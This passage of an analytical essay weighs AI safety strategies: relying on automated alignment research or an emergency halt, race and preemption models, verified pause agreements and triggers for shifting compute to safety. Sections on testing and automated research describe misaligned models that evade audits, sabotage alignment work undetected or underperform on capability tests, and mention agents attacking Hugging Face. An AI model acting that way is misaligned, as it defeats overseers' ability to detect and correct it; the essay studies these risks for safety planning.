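All of this depends on the backstop arriving. Nordhaus added in a footnote that if the resource is essential and there is no backstop, T is the time of extinction. He acknowledged that the technologies were unproven, but thought the economy could wait at least 100 years for them. The energy economist Verbruggen finds the backstop concept inspiring but calls the choice of nuclear power unfounded.

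When economists discussed the paper at a meeting, Arnold Packer pointed out that doubt about the backstop gives an oil owner a reason to sell now, before a substitute makes the oil worthless, while society has a reason to save some in case the substitute never comes. An AI developer's interests can conflict with society's in a similar way, because the developer profits from scaling while it is ahead, but everyone shares the loss if the remedy it was counting on fails to appear.

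In *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* (1974), Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal model this doubt mathematically. In their model, a substitute may arrive at any time, and once it does, the remaining resource no longer matters. A planner should therefore add the yearly chance of arrival to the ordinary discount rate. With a 3 percent discount rate and a 2 percent yearly chance of arrival, the planner acts as if the rate were 5 percent. The planner uses the resource somewhat faster than if there were no hope of a substitute, but keeps some in reserve until one arrives.

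The best-known dispute about a backstop is in climate policy. In many scenarios for limiting warming to 2°C, the world emits too much carbon dioxide for decades and removes the excess later in the century. Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters objected in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016) that nobody had shown removal would work at anything like the assumed scale. They called removal a high-stakes gamble, not an insurance policy, because if it fails, the emissions will already have happened. Klaus Lackner and colleagues replied that this description would sideline technologies the world may need.

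The two sides were partly answering different questions. Carbon removal can be worth researching even if the prospect of it is a bad reason to emit more today. Similarly, a developer can prepare AI systems to help with alignment research without scaling faster on the assumption that those systems will succeed. Partial failure may also be worse with AI. Carbon removal that achieves half of what people planned still provides roughly half the benefit, but a method that only half controls a superintelligent system may leave no chance to try again.

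### Backstops in AI plans and models

AI developers mostly count on AI systems to do the alignment research. People who doubt that this will work often count on an emergency halt instead. Barnett and Scher (2025) favour a global halt to developing and deploying frontier AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that now works mainly on AI policy. But they stress that the world can't yet carry one out. Governments would first have to build what the paper calls an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. That includes tracking specialised chips, deciding what has to stop and setting up bodies that can enforce the decision.

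An Off Switch that takes three years to build would come too late if developers had only one year's warning of the danger. Even a successful halt only provides more time. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks and think the research needed to resume safely could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also recommends preparing for a long pause, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. A separate difficulty is that rivals might not agree to stop.

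Formal models can contain a backstop too. In the main version of an illustrative scenario, Gan explicitly assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top human experts. Gan suggests that an expert-level AI still under control might help align its successors, and considers continuing danger in an appendix. But the assumption removes the hazard when it is highest. At full speed the hazard reaches 1.20 a month at the end, and half of that is state hazard, which would continue even if the developer never trained another model.

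Gan's formulas can show how much the risk depends on the backstop. With a 12-month pause at the start, the risk of catastrophe in the scenario is 40 percent if the backstop ends the danger on time. Suppose instead that nothing ends the danger, and the developer uses the final model for another year without scaling further while safety research continues at its usual rate. The state hazard starts that year at about 0.21 a month, and the cumulative hazard rises from 0.51 to 2.10, which brings the risk to 88 percent. If the backstop has an even chance of working on time, the risk is 64 percent. The pause still helps if the danger continues, because the risk without it would be above 99 percent. But a developer that looked only at the 40 percent figure would badly underestimate the remaining danger.

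*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, assumes that people will solve alignment well enough even after AI reaches human level. It does so to limit its forecast to technology, and warns that the assumption is "by no means a given". That is fair in a forecast, but it would be a mistake to use the forecast as a plan. The report also points out that systems nobody can control would be of little use for automated research. If the backstop failed, a developer might therefore also lose some of the capability progress it had expected.

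### The cost of assuming a backstop

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 50 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe if it shifts effort to alignment now. If it scales on instead, its chance is 80 percent if the backstop exists and 10 percent if it doesn't. Let *b* be the probability that it exists. Scaling on then succeeds with probability

0.8b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.7b

This equals 0.5 when b is 0.4/0.7, or about 57 percent. The developer should shift now if b is lower and keep scaling if it is higher.

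| Chance that the backstop exists | Success if scaling on | Success if shifting now | Gain from knowing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 57% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

If the true chance of a backstop is 40 percent, a developer that treats it as certain keeps scaling capabilities and lowers its chance of success by 0.12. If the true chance is 80 percent, a developer that assumes there is no backstop shifts to alignment research now and lowers its chance of success by 0.16.

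Worley (2018) argues in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* that, because outcomes cluster around complete success and catastrophe, it is worse to pursue a research programme that fails than to ignore one that would have worked. The example gives this some support, since the loss from trusting a backstop that certainly doesn't exist is 0.40, while the loss from ignoring one that certainly does is 0.30. Leaning towards caution therefore makes sense for a developer that has no idea what b is. But if it has good reason to put b at 80 percent, shifting now out of caution makes catastrophe more likely.

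The example favors scaling in one way, by assuming that a developer that shifts now gets no help from the backstop. In practice, such a developer could also use better AI systems when they arrive. If that raised its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.65 when the backstop exists, the break-even belief would rise from 57 to about 73 percent.

The last column of the table shows how much the developer would gain by learning whether the backstop exists before it chose. If the chance that it exists is 40 percent, the developer would keep scaling in those 40 percent of cases and shift to alignment research in the rest. Its chance of success would be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.62, which is 0.12 higher than if it shifted in every case. The gain is largest near the break-even point, where the developer is least sure what to do.

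Real tests are imperfect, and their value falls quickly as they become less reliable. With b at 40 percent, a test that is right 80 percent of the time is worth about 0.05. A test that is right two-thirds of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable result raises the developer's belief only to the break-even point of 57 percent. A few encouraging experiments with AI researchers may therefore be real evidence without justifying a change of plan.

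### Several approaches with one weakness

A developer can protect itself against the failure of one backstop by working on several. How much this helps depends on whether the backstops would fail for the same reasons. Suppose four approaches to alignment each have a 30 percent chance of working. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent.

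Now suppose that none of the four approaches can work unless some shared condition holds, such as people still being able to understand what advanced models are doing, and that this condition has a 50 percent chance of holding. If each approach has a 60 percent chance of working when the condition holds and none when it doesn't, its overall chance is still 30 percent. The chance that at least one works is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or 49 percent.

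Adding more approaches of the same kind hardly helps. If eight approaches were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be 94 percent, but if they all depend on the same condition, it can't exceed 50 percent. The developer would gain more from a single approach that doesn't need the condition, even one with only a 10 percent chance of working, because it would raise the overall chance of success from 49 to 54 percent. A rather unpromising project can therefore deserve support if it would fail for different reasons from the others.

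The same problem affects tests. Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes relying on many largely independent ways to catch misalignment. Researchers would audit a model at several points during training, for example by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found warning signs, they would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release. According to the essay, no single method is reliable enough, but half a dozen, each done to a high standard, should catch any dangerous misalignment in an early human-level system.

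An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether tests fail independently. Suppose one training attempt in five produces an aligned model, aligned models always pass, and each of six tests misses half of the misaligned ones. If the tests fail independently, only 1 in 64 misaligned models passes all six, and a model that passes has a 94 percent chance of being aligned. If a tenth of misaligned models can recognise and evade every test, about 11 percent of misaligned models pass all six, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls to 69 percent.

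The figure also depends on how often training succeeds. If only one attempt in 20 produces an aligned model, a model that passes six independent tests has a 77 percent chance of being aligned. Repeating the process until a model passes filters out only the misaligned models that the tests can catch. Anthropic calls this selection pressure. The essay suggests that researchers with excellent and varied tests might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three tests, even a handful of repetitions could lead to failure.

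Several of the methods work better if models write out their reasoning in a form people can follow, so they would all lose some of their value if models stopped doing this. The essay recommends looking for such shared weaknesses by having researchers who know all the defences deliberately train misaligned models to get past them. If the researchers succeed, the defences need work, but failure is only limited evidence of safety, because there are many kinds of misaligned model they didn't try.

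The two main backstops for AI, using AI systems to do alignment research and calling an emergency halt, could fail for the same reason. The first works only if people notice when the systems doing the research are misaligned, and the second only if people notice the emergency. A misaligned system that hides well could defeat both, so a developer that gives each backstop a 50 percent chance of working should not assume a 75 percent chance that at least one will work.

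### AI systems that do the alignment research

The case for automated alignment research is that capability scaling also produces better researchers. A developer could run thousands of copies of a model day and night, each as good as a human expert. Bostrom expects safety progress to jump once the dangerous system exists, partly because of this. The prospect of such automation is the strongest reason to leave alignment research until late.

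In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to a plan of this kind. Its new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use large amounts of compute to align superintelligence. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised 20 percent.

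The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a share of the compute OpenAI had at the time. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on it has, then 20 percent of today's compute is 5 percent of next year's and about 1 percent of the following year's. The plan therefore failed for a reason unrelated to whether AI can do alignment research. A backstop needs people and compute long before anyone relies on it, and a company can withdraw both.

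Before the team closed, it tested part of the idea. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether a weak supervisor can train a much stronger model, as people would have to do with superhuman AI. They used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label training examples for the far stronger GPT-4. With an adjustment that encouraged GPT-4 to favour its own answers when they differed from the labels, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was much better than its supervisor, but worse than it could have done with correct labels. The result is encouraging for cases where a supervisor makes honest mistakes, but less informative about cases where a strong model wants to mislead its supervisor.

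*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that automation is also a key focus of Anthropic's alignment team, but that AI companies have not publicly explained in detail how they would automate alignment work.

The most serious objection is that the automated researchers would already have to be trustworthy. *Putting up Bumpers* acknowledges this, although it favours the strategy. If the first automated researchers are misaligned and inclined to interfere, at best developers lose the use of their best tools because they can't trust them. At worst, developers do trust them, and the systems sabotage the research undetected and recommend a fix that doesn't work.

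EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has tried to quantify this problem. Its model divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into cooperative work, which helps people oversee the next generation of systems, and uncooperative work, which makes that oversight harder. Each kind of work tends to produce more of the same kind. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. People and cooperative systems find and correct part of the misbehaviour.

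Under EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share of AI labour settles at about 25 percent, well above the 10 percent that the group somewhat arbitrarily treats as the start of high risk. Either halving the leakage or making detection and repair three to six times as effective would bring the share just under 10 percent. Because all these values are plausible, EleutherAI considers both success and failure plausible, but it concludes that developers currently invest far too little in safety.

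Two of its findings bear on using AI research as a backstop. First, there is no single moment when people hand the work over and can check that doing so is safe. Control strengthens or weakens gradually as AI does more of the work. In a typical failure, uncooperative behaviour passes 20 percent about 1.4 years after AI starts to contribute as much as people do to AI development, and in the fastest failures it takes about five months. Second, observed misbehaviour usually rises with real misbehaviour, but every safe path has a dangerous one that looks almost the same.

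These numbers deserve less weight than the structure of the model behind them. EleutherAI assumes that all AI misbehaviour spreads itself to later systems, which it says is not true today. If most misbehaviour never spreads, the uncooperative share stays small. But if uncooperative systems vary widely in how well they spread, the danger could be greater than the model suggests. Even with better estimates, it will probably remain true that AI help is most available to a developer that already has its systems under control. That makes it a poor backstop, because a developer that has fallen behind loses the help when it needs it most.

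Defenders of automated alignment research reply that people only have to align systems at about the level of human experts, not a superintelligence, and that those systems can then help align stronger ones. According to *Putting up Bumpers*, a misaligned system at that level would find it very hard to escape notice. It would have to plan harm without leaving signs in its internal workings or written reasoning, and tell real opportunities from many artificial tests, while people regularly checked its work.

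The essay also argues that present methods have worked reasonably well, and that thorough testing might have caught almost all the naturally occurring misalignment found so far. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because nobody would know about misalignment that escaped every test. The essay dates from the time of Anthropic's Claude 3.7, well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Thorough testing might have caught that behaviour too, but the attack makes it harder to say that present methods have not failed badly.

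The essay's other main argument is that there may be no better choice, because a full understanding of alignment could take many years and competition may not allow developers to wait. That is a good reason to prepare AI researchers and ways to check them. It doesn't show that they will be good enough, and the essay doesn't claim they will be. The essay expects the approach to start failing once systems reason far better than people, and it counts on human-level AI to have opened up more options by then.

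Checking also limits how much AI can speed up research. If people have to do the checking, and it takes a fifth of a project's effort, even infinitely fast AI makes the project only five times faster. Letting AI systems check one another removes that limit but makes the result depend more on their alignment.

Automated research can work as a backstop only if AI systems are capable of the research, they are trustworthy enough to do it, and enough time and compute remain to use them before the danger arrives. If a developer is 80 percent confident of each condition, assuming the earlier ones hold, its confidence in the backstop is 0.8³, or 51 percent. In the invented example, where continuing to scale is better only if that confidence exceeds 57 percent, the developer should shift effort to alignment research now. It would need to be about 83 percent confident of each condition for relying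 on automated research to be the better choice.

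## How much delay a rival allows

The delays calculated so far apply only to a developer that nobody can overtake. For a developer with rivals, the best delay may be longer than its lead. Slowing down may also change how fast the rivals go, so the developer has to predict their response as well as the results of its own research.

### A deadline set by the lead

The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) attributes the difference to copying. In an illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and must rely on its own slower research, so it takes 12 months to catch up. A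 follower with as much compute as the leader would take only 4.4 months. A company that stops may therefore be caught in much less than a year if its closest competitor is a company of similar size.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan treats the year of delay as fixed and asks whether a regulator could promise both a deadline and a cap on the hazard of catastrophe. Under the deadline, no capability level arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The cap in the scenario is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month for each.

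Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the cap. Safety knowledge would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times (log₂ 57) to bring it down to the cap. If safety productivity equals the value Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements, a developer that spends all its compute on safety research needs 2.9 months for each halving, or at least 17.2 months in total. The developer has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more.

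If research were only half as productive, the same learning would take at least 34.4 months and the developer would have to break one of its two promises. It could keep both only if productivity were at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. A regulator that can't rule out a lower value can't guarantee both promises, whatever rule it chooses. Under one rule that Gan simulates, a developer slows down just enough to stay below the cap. Its delay grows from 12 months at the fitted productivity to 25 months at half that value and 52 months at a quarter, and no delay is long enough if no fix exists and research achieves nothing.

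The cap also allows a high total risk, because a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. The risk in Gan's simulations is much lower only because the hazard stays well below the cap for most of the period.

### Learning first, then replaying development

A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but not enough, because a developer that spends all its compute on safety research never builds the next model. Gan therefore proposes a schedule that a developer could follow, called learn-then-replay. The developer spends all its compute on safety research for the first 12 months, holding capability constant, and then follows its original full-speed path exactly a year late.

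Gan assumes that the developer's compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples during the year of learning. In the second phase, the developer can therefore do the same capability research with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, and spend the remaining 87.5 percent on safety.

The developer can keep both promises on this schedule if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Most of the gap between 0.57 and 0.69 comes from step hazard. The 0.57 figure counts only the danger of having the final model, but a developer moving at full speed faces an equal danger from the last step, so it must halve the danger one more time. At 0.69 of the fitted value, the schedule leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. At the fitted value, it leaves 2 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

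Customers, however, get nothing for 30 months. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling during that time, which is hard to believe of a company with no customers. The schedule would be more realistic if the developer had better evidence about productivity. If it could rule out productivity below the fitted value, it would need only 7.5 months of learning and could then give customers 39 percent of its compute. It would lose 4.1 percent of the value of its services over five years, compared with 13 percent under the stricter schedule.

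The schedule also depends on early research remaining useful for later models. If half of the knowledge is lost as capability rises, learn-then-replay works only if productivity is above the fitted value.

### Races in which disaster hurts everyone

Treating the deadline as fixed means assuming that the rival goes at the same speed whatever the developer does. Race models don't make this assumption, and their results differ on whether greater danger makes rivals more careful.

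Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each competitor chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and a lower level improves its chance of winning. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers choose a safety level of 0.9, have equal chances of winning, and value only their own victory. Each expects 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the prize. If one drops to 0.8 and its chance of winning rises to 60 percent, it expects 0.48 and the other expects 0.36. The other does better by dropping to 0.8 as well, and each expects only 0.40.

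The result depends on how much each developer minds losing to the other. A developer that would be as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own would never cut safety here, because that would lower the overall chance of avoiding disaster from 90 percent to 84 percent. The pressure to cut safety is also weaker when the competitors' abilities vary widely, because safety then has less effect on who wins. The risk of disaster falls from 20 percent to 16 percent if only one developer keeps its safety at 0.9, and to 10 percent if both do.

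Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) assume a fixed pool of resources for the whole industry and find that dividing it among more developers shifts resources towards speed, as Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. One developer's restraint does not change that division.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a bleaker result, in which each of two rivals ready to deploy a powerful system does better by deploying before the other, even though both would be better off if neither deployed. The first to deploy gets nearly all the benefit of an aligned system, while a misaligned system ruins both equally. Suppose that deployment costs 10, an aligned system is worth 100, ruin is a loss of 1,000 for each side, and the chance of alignment is 80 percent. The first to deploy expects 80 − 200 − 10, or −130, and the other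 expects −200, so deploying first is better by 70.

If ruin meant a loss of 2,000 instead, the payoffs would be −330 and −400, and deploying first would still be better by 70. The loss from ruin cancels out because each side bears it whoever deploys. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

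The cancellation holds only if the rival is certain to deploy when the developer waits. If there is some chance that the rival would wait too, and nobody gains or loses anything when both wait, the size of the disaster matters again. With ruin at 1,000, waiting is better if that chance is above 35 percent, and with ruin at 2,000 the threshold falls to 17.5 percent, so a worse disaster strengthens the case for waiting. Tan acknowledges that an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins, allows stable cooperation when the danger is large enough.

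Sharing the prize also weakens the incentive to go first, but in this example removing the suicide region completely would require giving the loser about 49 percent of the prize, a split that a developer can't arrange alone.

### When danger slows a race

In Tan's model, each side makes one irreversible decision. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and each sees what the other does. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate that neither firm controls. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a hazard that can grow as that firm moves further past the threshold. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

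At low hazards, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At high hazards, firms do not race without limit, and pacing themselves by the safety threshold is an equilibrium. At intermediate hazards, either racing or restraint can happen, because each firm does what it expects its rival to do.

In the model, both firms prefer pacing together to racing together only if racing is dangerous enough. Suppose that racing raises both firms' profits by 20 percent a year and that the safety threshold rises half as fast as capability could. Pacing then lowers their profit growth by 10 percentage points a year, so they are better off pacing if racing carries a constant hazard above 0.10 a year. If the safety threshold rose only a tenth as fast as capability could, the hazard would have to exceed 0.18. Rivals are therefore harder to slow down when alignment research makes little progress,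 which is also when slowing down may matter most.

The leading firm can benefit from pausing even if its rival does not, because its own speed affects the hazard and it can start again when the rival catches up. A pause by the firm behind does not lower the present hazard. Firms are less likely to keep holding back if they can hide new capabilities for a time, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The model also assumes that neither firm can speed up safety by working on it, so it leaves out the choice that matters most to a developer with limited compute, which is how much of that compute to spend on safety.

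There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to falling behind, and also to the opponent's behaviour and what happened in the first round. These findings came from exploratory analysis, and each player's risk-taking endangered only that player. The experiment supports the idea that a lead makes caution easier, but it doesn't test whether the risk of a shared catastrophe deters people from unsafe choices.

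### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies restraint by one developer, again in an illustrative scenario. Three developers each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize.

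A developer in this race accepts another month of delay only if that month removes at least 0.083 of cumulative hazard. If a common rule set one share for all three developers, the threshold would be 0.0025, which reflects only the cost of receiving profits later. Of the difference, 0.005 arises because each developer counts only its own third of the hazard it creates, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

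| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of development | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One restrains itself, two respond | 0.06% and 35% | about 20 months for the two | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

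If the rule makes only one developer almost end its capability research, the risk falls only 27 percent as much as it would if the rule bound all three. Gan also considers a case in which all three raise their safety share from 5 to 25 percent. They respond to the lower danger by putting 75 percent of their compute into capability research, taking compute away from customers, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. More alignment research therefore reduces risk less in a race than it would at a fixed pace.

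These results depend heavily on the contest. Gan had no measurement of its strength and chose a value that makes racing developers spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research. The model shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain such a race, but does not show that the contest causes it. If racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, a common rule lowers that risk to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains less of the gap.

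The common rule also doesn't account for foreign rivals. It would take 69 months, but the AI Futures Project thinks the leading country has only a year. If delay is limited to 12 months and safety's share stays at 5 percent, even the best common rule leaves a 47 percent risk.

### Racing to earn time for safety

Some developers argue that they should race because they care about safety. On this view, a cautious developer needs a large enough lead to stop near the dangerous level and use that lead for alignment research. Supporters of racing also argue that better models can help with alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note this argument in *Against racing to AGI* but reject the conclusion that developers should race.

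In Tan's model, a developer that believes its own system is safer has a further reason to deploy first. If it puts its chance of alignment at 85 percent and its rival's at 80, the advantage of deploying first in the earlier example rises from 70 to 125. Of that increase, 50 comes from the lower chance of ruin, and this part grows with the harm the developer expects ruin to cause. The developers most afraid of catastrophe may therefore have the strongest reason to race. Tan describes Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as all justifying speed by claiming to be safer than their rivals, though they can't all be the safest.

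Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing shortens the time for safety research at every capability level. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it, so they will know less when models reach the dangerous level.

To compare the two arguments, suppose that five levels of capability come before the dangerous one, and that a developer and its rival both spend six months at each, reaching the dangerous level after 30 months. If the developer races, it spends three months at each and could reach the dangerous level after 15. It instead stays at the fifth level, doing safety research, until the rival reaches the dangerous one.

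| Rival's response | Lead to spend | Value of a month at the fifth level, compared with an earlier month, that makes racing better |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its pace, arrives in month 30 | 15 months | More than 1 |
| Speeds up, arrives in month 20 | 5 months | More than 6 |
| Matches the developer, arrives in month 15 | None | Racing is never better |

The decision to race depends mostly on how the rival responds. If the rival doesn't react, racing lets the developer do more of its research with better models without reducing the total research time. If the rival speeds up, the developer loses research time, and the remaining months have to be much more productive to make up for it. A leader whose discoveries supply most of its rival's progress, as in Gan's scenario, would speed up the rival even if the rival made no extra effort.

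A lead may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies cannot prevent capable states from stealing their models, and that competitors can train their own systems on a leading model's answers. A state that fears permanent domination might sabotage the leader's data centres. The leader also has to be willing to stop. In Gan's contest, a developer a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. It would have to give up that advantage to spend the year on safety.

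The case for racing is stronger if the rival will race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure what a country should do if it is certain of this. They model the choice as a prisoner's dilemma and, to reflect the dangers, lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. But a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0, so racing is still the better reply. Their conclusion depends on the claim that the rival hasn't settled on a decision, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race while offers to cooperate make it less likely to.

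### What an agreement changes

An agreement lets a developer or country pause for longer than its lead. In Gan's two-country scenario, the risk that either country causes a catastrophe is 80 percent if both race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27 percent if both do. The one-year joint pause lowers the risk only slightly more than the leader's pause, but a leader pausing alone has used up its lead by the end of that year. If both countries pause for two years, the risk falls to 7 percent.

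The 7 percent figure applies if the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If the follower keeps developing until it reaches the same level, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79 percent. An agreement that covers the pause but not how both sides resume could therefore achieve very little.

Each side also has a reason to cheat. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. No evidence supports these values. With them, a country that expects to be caught with probability *p* prefers to comply when

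2.5 ≥ 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p)

which is true if p is at least 32 percent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without being sure to catch it. But 32 percent is a low standard for safety, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

Inspectors have to detect cheating on a pause before a secret programme catches up, and they have less time the longer the pause lasts. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme could close it faster. In Gan's scenario, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

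Faster detection costs more, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement. Under Gan's assumed costs, the agreement can hold only while inspectors have at least 6.9 months to detect cheating, which they do until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from holding even at the start. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, they gain more from the pause and less from cheating, so the agreement can hold until month 25.5. With equal compute, a follower six months behind would need only 4.4 months even at the start, which is below the 6.9-month minimum, so the original terms would never work.

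Gan assumes that the follower benefits from cheating if it overtakes the paused leader even briefly. If only reaching the final level first matters, cheating would fail in this scenario, because the leader restarts and still gets there before the follower. The dates are therefore too pessimistic for countries that care only about the final result.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China, would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. That is much longer than any of these limits, so its monitoring would have to be much cheaper or faster than Gan assumes. The countries could also limit how many chips each adds during the pause. This would directly slow the loss of response time, but it would leave them less compute for safety research and for learn-then-replay when development resumes.

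## Setting conditions for a shift and keeping to them

A developer that has estimated its chance of finding a fix and the length of its lead still has to decide when to shift effort. It can decide as events unfold or write a rule beforehand. A usable rule specifies what the developer will measure, what result triggers a shift, how much effort moves and where, and what ends the shift. Outsiders can check whether the developer follows the rule only if someone outside the company sees the measurements.

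The decision to shift gets harder to make well as it approaches, because by then the developer may have a model it could sell, a rival a few months behind and staff who want to finish the job. Ending a pause can be just as hard. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares people who keep postponing a launch, thinking "not today" each time the new date arrives, to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water.

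### Kinds of trigger

A developer can tie a shift to a date, a share of compute, a level of capability, an estimate of risk or a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Trigger | What an outsider has to see | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Whether training has stopped or slowed | The danger comes earlier or later than the date |
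| Fixed share of compute | What each block of compute is doing | Capability work passes as safety work |
| Capability threshold | Test scores of unreleased models | Models underperform on purpose, or capability jumps past the line between tests |
| Risk cap | An estimate of the hazard | Assessors misjudge the risk or give in to pressure |
| Safety case | The argument and the evidence behind it | Reviewers accept a persuasive case for an unsafe system |

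Conditions based on dates or compute shares are the easiest to check, but they don't depend on what safety research finds. Gan compares the choice between fixing compute shares and capping the hazard to an old one in economics, between fixing a price and fixing a quantity. If a regulator fixes compute shares, new capabilities arrive on the same dates however productive safety research is, but the risk varies with that productivity. If the regulator caps the hazard, the length of the delay varies instead.

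A risk cap did not do best in Gan's simulations, although it targets the danger directly. Across ten illustrative versions of how safety research might work, minimum compute shares for safety lowered the risk of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause that moved capability compute to safety lowered it by 21 to 68. The cap lowered the risk by as much as 74 points in one version but raised it by 24 in another. Gan's cap causes most of its delay late in development, when the models already in use are dangerous. A developer could avoid some of this delay by doing more safety research before it reaches the cap.

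A capability threshold has to sit well below the dangerous level, with a margin for the capability a developer will gain between tests and while it is stopping. In Gan's main scenario, the hazard at full speed passes the cap of 0.0492 a month shortly after month 13. Suppose the developers test every three months and use that cap as their trigger. By the paper's formulas, the hazard is 0.035 at month 12, so they pass, and 0.10 at month 15, so they fail. If they need another month to stop, the hazard reaches 0.18, and they will have run a 24 percent chance of catastrophe since crossing the cap.

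### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project proposes starting with the simplest form of pacing and moving to harder ones as regulators learn. Its proposals are for governments, but a company could adopt most of them.

The simplest option is a temporary pause in which all compute serves customers. Auditors only have to confirm that no compute is training or improving models. Companies could still get around this by generating training data before the pause and using it after, and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. The group treats this pause as a stopgap.

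The next option sets minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research. The group suggests starting the safety minimum at about 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow if companies spent all of it on capability. Regulators would raise it to perhaps 25 percent once the work was producing safety progress without much capability progress. Companies would also have to stop training on customer data and stop buying AI-generated data, or the compute that serves customers could help build the next model. Because the safety research must be published, companies may keep their best code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models that matter.

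As an alternative to minimum shares, companies could use only older models for AI research, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This slows development most when progress is fastest. The public would also usually get a model before the company uses it to build the next one. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, which the group thinks they could learn with practice.

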